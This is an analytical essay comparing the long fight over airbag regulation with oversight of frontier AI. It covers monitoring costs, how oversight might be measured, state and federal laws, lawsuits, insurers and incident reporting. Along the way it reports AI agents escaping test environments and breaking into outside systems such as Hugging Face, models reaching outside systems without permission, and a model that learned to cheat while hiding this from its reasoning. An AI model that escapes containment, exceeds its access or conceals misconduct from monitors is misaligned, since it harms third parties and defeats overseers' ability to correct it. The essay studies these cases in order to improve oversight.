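eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the computing cost as a fifth of a cluster. That overstates it. If monitoring adds 20 units of computing to every 100, it takes 20 out of 120, or a sixth, and only for the work that OpenAI monitors. The figure also varies a great deal between workloads. It is still high by the standard of the airbag, which at NHTSA's 1984 price of $320 added about 3% to the price of an average new car. The company told The Register that it would not pass the cost directly to customers.

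Debate would probably cost more than monitoring. If two debaters each write as much as the original answer in each of three rounds, they produce six times as much text as the answer, and having a judge read it adds to the cost. A developer could spend less by using debate on only a sample of answers.

Labour costs depend on how hard the work is to check. If each mark in the mathematics study took 30 seconds, the whole set took about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. A large company could afford that. But the problems were school competition mathematics, and few people could check advanced research at that speed. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as its models write it.

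The performance a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable is called the "monitorability tax". Baker and colleagues used the term for the gains a company might have to forgo by not training directly on the reasoning. Penalising bad thoughts can make a model behave better in the short run, so not penalising them can mean accepting a somewhat worse product.

The tax can also take the form of extra computing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A company could therefore replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer and performs equally well. The smaller model's reasoning would be easier to monitor, but each answer would need more computing. The paper also found that reinforcement learning at current scales had not made reasoning much harder to monitor. On that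 evidence the tax is modest today, but it could rise quickly if models that reason without words turn out to be much cheaper or more capable.

### Do developers resist?

The comparison with airbags assumes that AI developers resist costly oversight. They could refuse to work on a method, decline to pay for it, or oppose a law that requires it. Carmakers did each of these at some point, but seldom all at once.

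AI companies show little sign of refusing these oversight methods. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic carried out many of the experiments on debate, critique and weak-to-strong training. But Ford and General Motors also paid for much of the early work on airbags, so research spending is a poor predictor of what a company will do once a method is ready.

There is stronger evidence that developers have declined to pay for oversight. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of much more capable systems. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company acknowledged in August that its existing monitoring had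 not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools, and it expanded the coverage after the incident.

Since then OpenAI has accepted large costs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks because it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole sessions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, "didn't quite meet the bar".

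OpenAI reviewed these changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI wrote that these stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

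A company has an interest in describing itself as careful, particularly after a serious incident. But pauses and a delayed release are expensive, and OpenAI would have had cheaper ways to improve its image. The evidence is also mostly about one company. It supports the view that developers spend too little on oversight until something goes wrong, and it counts against the view that they will spend nothing.

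Their record on AI legislation is mixed. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of more than $100 million that campaigned against what it saw as excessive state regulation.

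OpenAI has since announced that it wants mandatory national safety requirements and supports four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI also asks governments to require developers to secure their systems in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Brockman himself signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, which proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

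This could be a real change of mind, and it also suits a company that is already paying for safeguards, since a common rule would make its competitors pay too. In 1970 General Motors offered to make airbags standard, but five years later it opposed a rule requiring them. A company's support for a future requirement is therefore weaker evidence of what it will accept than its position on a specific bill. None of the bills named here would require a developer to use debate or any other method of scalable oversight. Nobody has tested whether developers would resist such a rule.

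### What would a rule measure?

Standard 208 limited the forces that a crash dummy could experience, and NHTSA lost in court in 1972 because it had specified the dummy too loosely to produce repeatable readings. A rule on AI oversight would also need a repeatable test, but developers and regulators have no agreed test that separates adequate from inadequate oversight.

The best candidates measure how well a monitor can read a model. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test. The first changes the question, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. The second checks whether the monitor can tell how the model went about a task, and the third checks whether it can detect a property of the result, such as cheating. Their score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases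 it correctly clears, so 90% on both gives 0.81.

The score depends on both the model and the monitor. OpenAI explains in its account of the work that a better monitor can raise the score without any change in the model. Two regulators with different monitors could therefore get different results on the same model, which was the problem with the 1971 dummy. A rule could name one monitor, but that monitor would soon be out of date.

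Other proposals leave open what the test should be. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person could follow a model's reasoning, as an early warning that the reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. It does not test whether the model is trying to mislead the reader. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that monitoring needs, with an indicator for each. One is that reading the reasoning must reveal more than watching the model's actions. The paper specifies what developers should disclose but lets them choose how to measure it. That is sensible while methods are improving, but it would not satisfy a court that wanted identical results.

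A closer equivalent of the crash test is to plant an attack. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues to direct an AI system to sabotage experiments and count how often the company's oversight catches it. If the oversight caught all of 300 independent attempts, the company could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred attempts of that kind. The company would learn little about how well its oversight catches kinds of attack that nobody had thought to plant.

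Unlike a crash-test dummy, a capable model might also behave differently because it is in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how systems perform in tests before release and in use.

Some proposals rely on human judgment instead. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they could not, the work would pause until they could. These audits would measure something real, but two examiners may grade the same answers differently. Safety cases have a similar limit, because someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

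For example, early in 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Neither side could cite a measurement that would settle the dispute.

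Measuring when a rule should apply is easier. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested that developers use it to compare their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but pointed out that they don't reflect anything a model learns after its initial training and are hard to compare between companies. Perplexity doesn't measure whether oversight is good, but regulators could use it to decide which models need extra oversight, much as the 1977 rule used a car's wheelbase to set its compliance date.

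OpenAI had called for common measurements in September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Its 30 November proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold, beginning with how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out.

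## Do the pressures that ended the airbag delay act on AI developers?

The 1984 rule set a date after which carmakers could not sell a car without a passive restraint, and most carmakers then turned to airbags because buyers disliked automatic belts. AI developers face the same kinds of pressure from lawmakers, courts, insurers and customers. So far lawmakers and state prosecutors have pushed hardest. But as of early December 2026, no American law set a minimum level of oversight for developers, and the main federal commitments were voluntary.

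### Laws, promises and bills

| Measure | Status | What it asks of large developers | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | Plan |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, overseen by a new state office | Plan |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Plan and audit |
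| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight | Audit |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Independent assessment, without binding federal safety standards | Audit |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent assessment and federal approval before release | Audit and license |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Accept federal evaluators and meet federal safety standards | Result |
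| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Result |

None of these names a method of scalable oversight such as debate, as the 1991 law named the airbag.

SB 53 set the pattern for the other states. It requires large developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, to write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Each company decides what goes into its framework, as if each carmaker in 1970 had written its own crash test. California can penalize a company for breaking its own commitments, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments to break. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's paper, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers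 and the attorney general's suspicions.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that the act also requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. The main addition is an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That power could matter more than anything now in the statute, because the office may be able to make a vague duty more specific as methods improve.

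Illinois went further in July. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification the significant new step, since earlier laws relied on documents that developers wrote themselves. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A company's framework must also cover risks from models it uses only internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit checks compliance, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

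The fines are small. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the audit. An early federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have allowed $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A violation lasting a month would have cost the same company up to 6% of its revenue. The 1966 car safety law also set low maximum fines, but it banned the sale of cars that failed a standard, and that ban gave Standard 208 its force.

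President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the federal accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should control its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, have an outsider assess them, and have independent board members oversee the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

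In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord is still quicker than Illinois, whose audits begin a year later.

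The bills in Congress are stronger on paper. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place federal evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff or customers use them. It would also let the regulator require a developer to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Of all the measures, this provision comes closest to requiring scalable oversight, and it is a performance standard. Someone would still have to define a level of oversight and a way to measure it, a problem NHTSA failed to solve with its first test dummy.

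Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. That is fast by car industry standards, since General Motors once asked for 48 months. Hashim and colleagues think it is far too slow for AI, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, is narrower. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). A regulator could test that ability more easily than the quality of oversight, because it can order a shutdown and time it. But the ability to shut a system down helps only if someone notices the problem first.

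Missing tests would weaken several of these measures. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework and found that the proposal's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Regulators faced a similar gap in 1970, but they had at least settled on a barrier, a speed and limits on the crash's effects on the dummy.

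### Which of these could simply lapse?

In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court made NHTSA give adequate reasons for repealing its passive restraint rule. That protection covers agency regulations, but few current AI measures are agency regulations.

California, New York and Illinois passed statutes, which their legislatures can repeal without giving reasons, so courts would not apply the *State Farm* test to a repeal. The laws are still fairly secure, since a repeal needs a public vote and the Illinois bill had sponsors from both parties. Any rules that New York's new office writes would have a further safeguard, because New York courts also ask whether a state agency's decision was arbitrary and capricious.

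The accord has no such protection. A company can stop complying, and a later president can ignore it. Coleman's 1977 agreements with the carmakers were contracts, and even those ended within the first months of the next administration. The federal review of frontier models that Trump set up by executive order on 2 June 2026 is also unprotected, because the next president can revoke the order by signing another. The review is voluntary, and its terms were still secret in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to Trump asking for their release. If officials dropped an unpublished framework, outsiders might not know what had changed.

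A public promise has some legal force while a company still claims to keep it. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), noted that the announcement had no enforcement terms, but that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice. This gives companies more reason to be honest about their promises than to keep them, because a company that openly withdraws a promise deceives nobody.

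The bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act became law, the Commerce Department's rules under it would be the first federal AI safety standards that an administration had to justify repealing.

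The greater threat to the state laws has been federal preemption. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies develop frontier models, including rules on training and evaluation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. States could still have applied their general consumer protection and product liability laws. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, kept a similar limit on state rules about development, according to the online essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. Its sponsors wanted developers to have "a single, clear national standard", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

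All three of the main December bills would let states keep stronger laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call it a floor, not a ceiling (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Within six months, the debate had moved from suspending state laws to adding to them. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* still warns of possible opposition from the federal executive under a December 2025 order that called for a minimally burdensome national policy, although a president cannot cancel a state law by order alone.

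### A suit over missing oversight

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The case is the closest AI equivalent so far to a suit over a missing airbag, because the state's central claim is that adequate oversight would have prevented the harm.

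The complaint relies on two California laws. The first bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The state claims OpenAI told the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant watch, but removed safeguards during experiments and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second law lets the state sue over a public nuisance, a condition that endangers many people at once. A court can order the company to remove the danger as well as pay. Three paint makers paid $305 million in 2019 to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint.

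No court has ruled on these allegations. The deception claim is probably the easier one to prove, because the state can compare OpenAI's statements with its internal records. But if a company's descriptions of its monitoring become evidence against it, its lawyers may advise it to describe less. In 1972, the Sixth Circuit similarly used General Motors' optimism about airbags against the company's competitors.

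Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state claims that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted summaries (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Florida has also sued OpenAI over the release and marketing of ChatGPT, including to children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That case is about a product on sale, so it puts little direct pressure on how a company supervises models in training.

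Private plaintiffs have a harder time. A person suing for negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a company can argue that nobody could have predicted what an autonomous agent did. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, has published a proposal for courts to use clear categories that favor plaintiffs when deciding whether a developer owes a duty of care. Courts would examine the facts of each case only to decide whether the developer was careless and how directly it caused the injury. California's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years.

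Two proposals in Congress would make such suits easier. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create liability for the companies that develop and deploy them, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Either would matter more to oversight than the state safety laws, which leave enforcement to officials. For example, only New York's attorney general can sue under the state's RAISE Act, according to Mondaq's account of the version before the final amendments.

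AI plaintiffs are in one respect better placed than Alexis Geier was. Her suit failed because it conflicted with Elizabeth Dole's plan for a mixture of restraints. No federal agency has adopted a similar plan for AI oversight, so developers can't use that defense. They could if Congress or a regulator let companies choose among oversight methods and declared that variety was the purpose.

### Insurers who can leave

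Car insurers joined the airbag campaign because they were already paying for crash injuries and had no practical way to stop. Insurers that cover AI companies and their customers can instead exclude AI risks from their policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plan to use the exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

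An exclusion puts some pressure on developers, because they and their customers then bear the losses. But an insurer that has excluded the risk saves nothing when oversight improves, so it has no financial reason to pay for advertising, research and a long court case, as Allstate and State Farm did.

Some insurers moved the other way in 2025. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed with the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, AIUC, combined insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard. These products come close to basing premiums on oversight, because the insurer examines the system before covering it. But they are meant for businesses that sell or use AI tools, and it is unclear whether any insurer charges a frontier developer less for better supervision of its training runs.

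Such a discount would be hard to calculate. Suppose each of six developers has a 2% chance of a major loss each year, and good oversight halves it. For a 50% chance of detecting that difference at 95% confidence, an insurer would need about 2,300 company-years of claims, split equally between companies with and without good oversight. Six companies would take nearly 400 years to produce that much data. State Farm declined to give an airbag discount because it lacked data, even though thousands of cars already had airbags. An AI insurer would have to rely on audits and tests, as the new policies do, and trust that the tests predicted losses.

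### Can buyers choose better oversight?

Car buyers in 1990 could see whether a car had an airbag, while customers for an AI model see a system card, the report a developer publishes about the model's abilities and risks. A group of senators wrote in a letter on AI transparency that these reports are the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models, according to the office of Sen. Katie Britt. Shoppers can compare nutrition labels because every food maker measures the same things in the same way, but system cards have no common scale.

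State law will make more information public, including developers' frameworks and transparency reports, and the Illinois law has rules on publishing audit results. But New York lets a developer redact its transparency report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the Wiley alert explains. Details of how a company monitors its models may qualify on several of these grounds, and some redactions will be justified because attackers could use them.

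Even a well-informed buyer may have little reason to pay for better oversight. An airbag protects the person who buys it. Monitoring agents that work on a customer's own files benefits the customer in the same way, and a business might well pay extra for it. But monitoring during training mostly protects strangers. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company, OpenAI's customers did not bear the main harm, and they could have bought the same product at the same price without learning how closely OpenAI had monitored it. Economists call such harm an external cost, and rules and lawsuits usually handle it better than buyers do.

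Publicity helped airbags because survivors could tell their stories, as the two drivers in Virginia did in 1990. When a monitor stops an AI model from doing damage, there is no survivor to tell the story, and the company may prefer not to mention the incident.

Large buyers have more leverage. Before the public wanted airbags, the federal government bought Ford Tempos equipped with them. OpenAI's proposed framework includes a similar condition on government purchases, though the Institute for Security and Technology counts it among the requirements that depend on methods that don't yet exist. A government department could still ask developers for simpler information now, such as what share of their training runs they monitor and how quickly their staff respond to an alert.

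AI developers do face pressure from their own staff, which carmakers barely did. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. At General Motors in the 1970s, Edward Cole's support for airbags was unusual enough to split the company's leadership. Because the 2026 statement asks governments to act, it supports a common rule more than it commits any one company to spend money.

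### Who counts the incidents?

Car crashes were frequent and public. Police recorded them, insurers paid the claims, and anyone could add up the deaths. Those records eventually settled most of the arguments about how well airbags and belts worked.

AI developers usually hold the equivalent information themselves. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Sometimes someone else learns of an incident first. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after it began.

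The 80 cases also complicate the claim that few small warnings come before a large harm from AI. There were many warnings about agents escaping from tests, but the public did not see them. Mascellino reports that, among other companies, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems from test environments without permission, and Meta disclosed one. Once some incidents became public, lawmakers responded much faster than they had to the first airbag evidence. The September accord specifically tells companies to ensure that their models do not hack other systems.

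Reporting laws are supposed to make the count less dependent on leaks and lawsuits. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York will give them 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. The European Union imposes a similar duty, and its purpose, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, is to reduce the gap between what frontier companies know and what governments know. The article argues for reading the legal definition broadly enough to include cybersecurity breaches, because a narrow reading would defeat that purpose.

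Even if AI developers reported every incident they found, the counts would be less useful than counts of crash deaths. A crash is visible whether or not the car has an airbag, but a company finds many AI incidents only if its oversight is good enough to notice them. Suppose two developers each lose control of a model 100 times in a year, and one's monitors catch 80 of the cases while the other's catch 20. If both report honestly, the company with the worse monitors appears four times as safe. A regulator would have to test the monitors separately, for example by planting incidents, before it could interpret the reports.

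Models that hide their misconduct make this worse. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, a model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so a drop in reports could mean either that models had become safer or that they had become harder to catch. Crash statistics did not have this problem, because cars do not learn to avoid detection.

The most serious harms from AI may also come without smaller ones that regulators could learn from first. A car crash kills a few people at most, so regulators could learn from thousands of crashes and correct the airbag as they went, although children died in the process. If a single AI failure could do far more damage, waiting for a reliable count of harms would mean accepting that damage first. American law does not always require an agency to wait. The D.C. Circuit let Brock Adams's 1977 rule rest mainly on crash tests. An AI regulator could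 ask for the same latitude, but it would need tests that resemble real use closely enough for a court to trust them.
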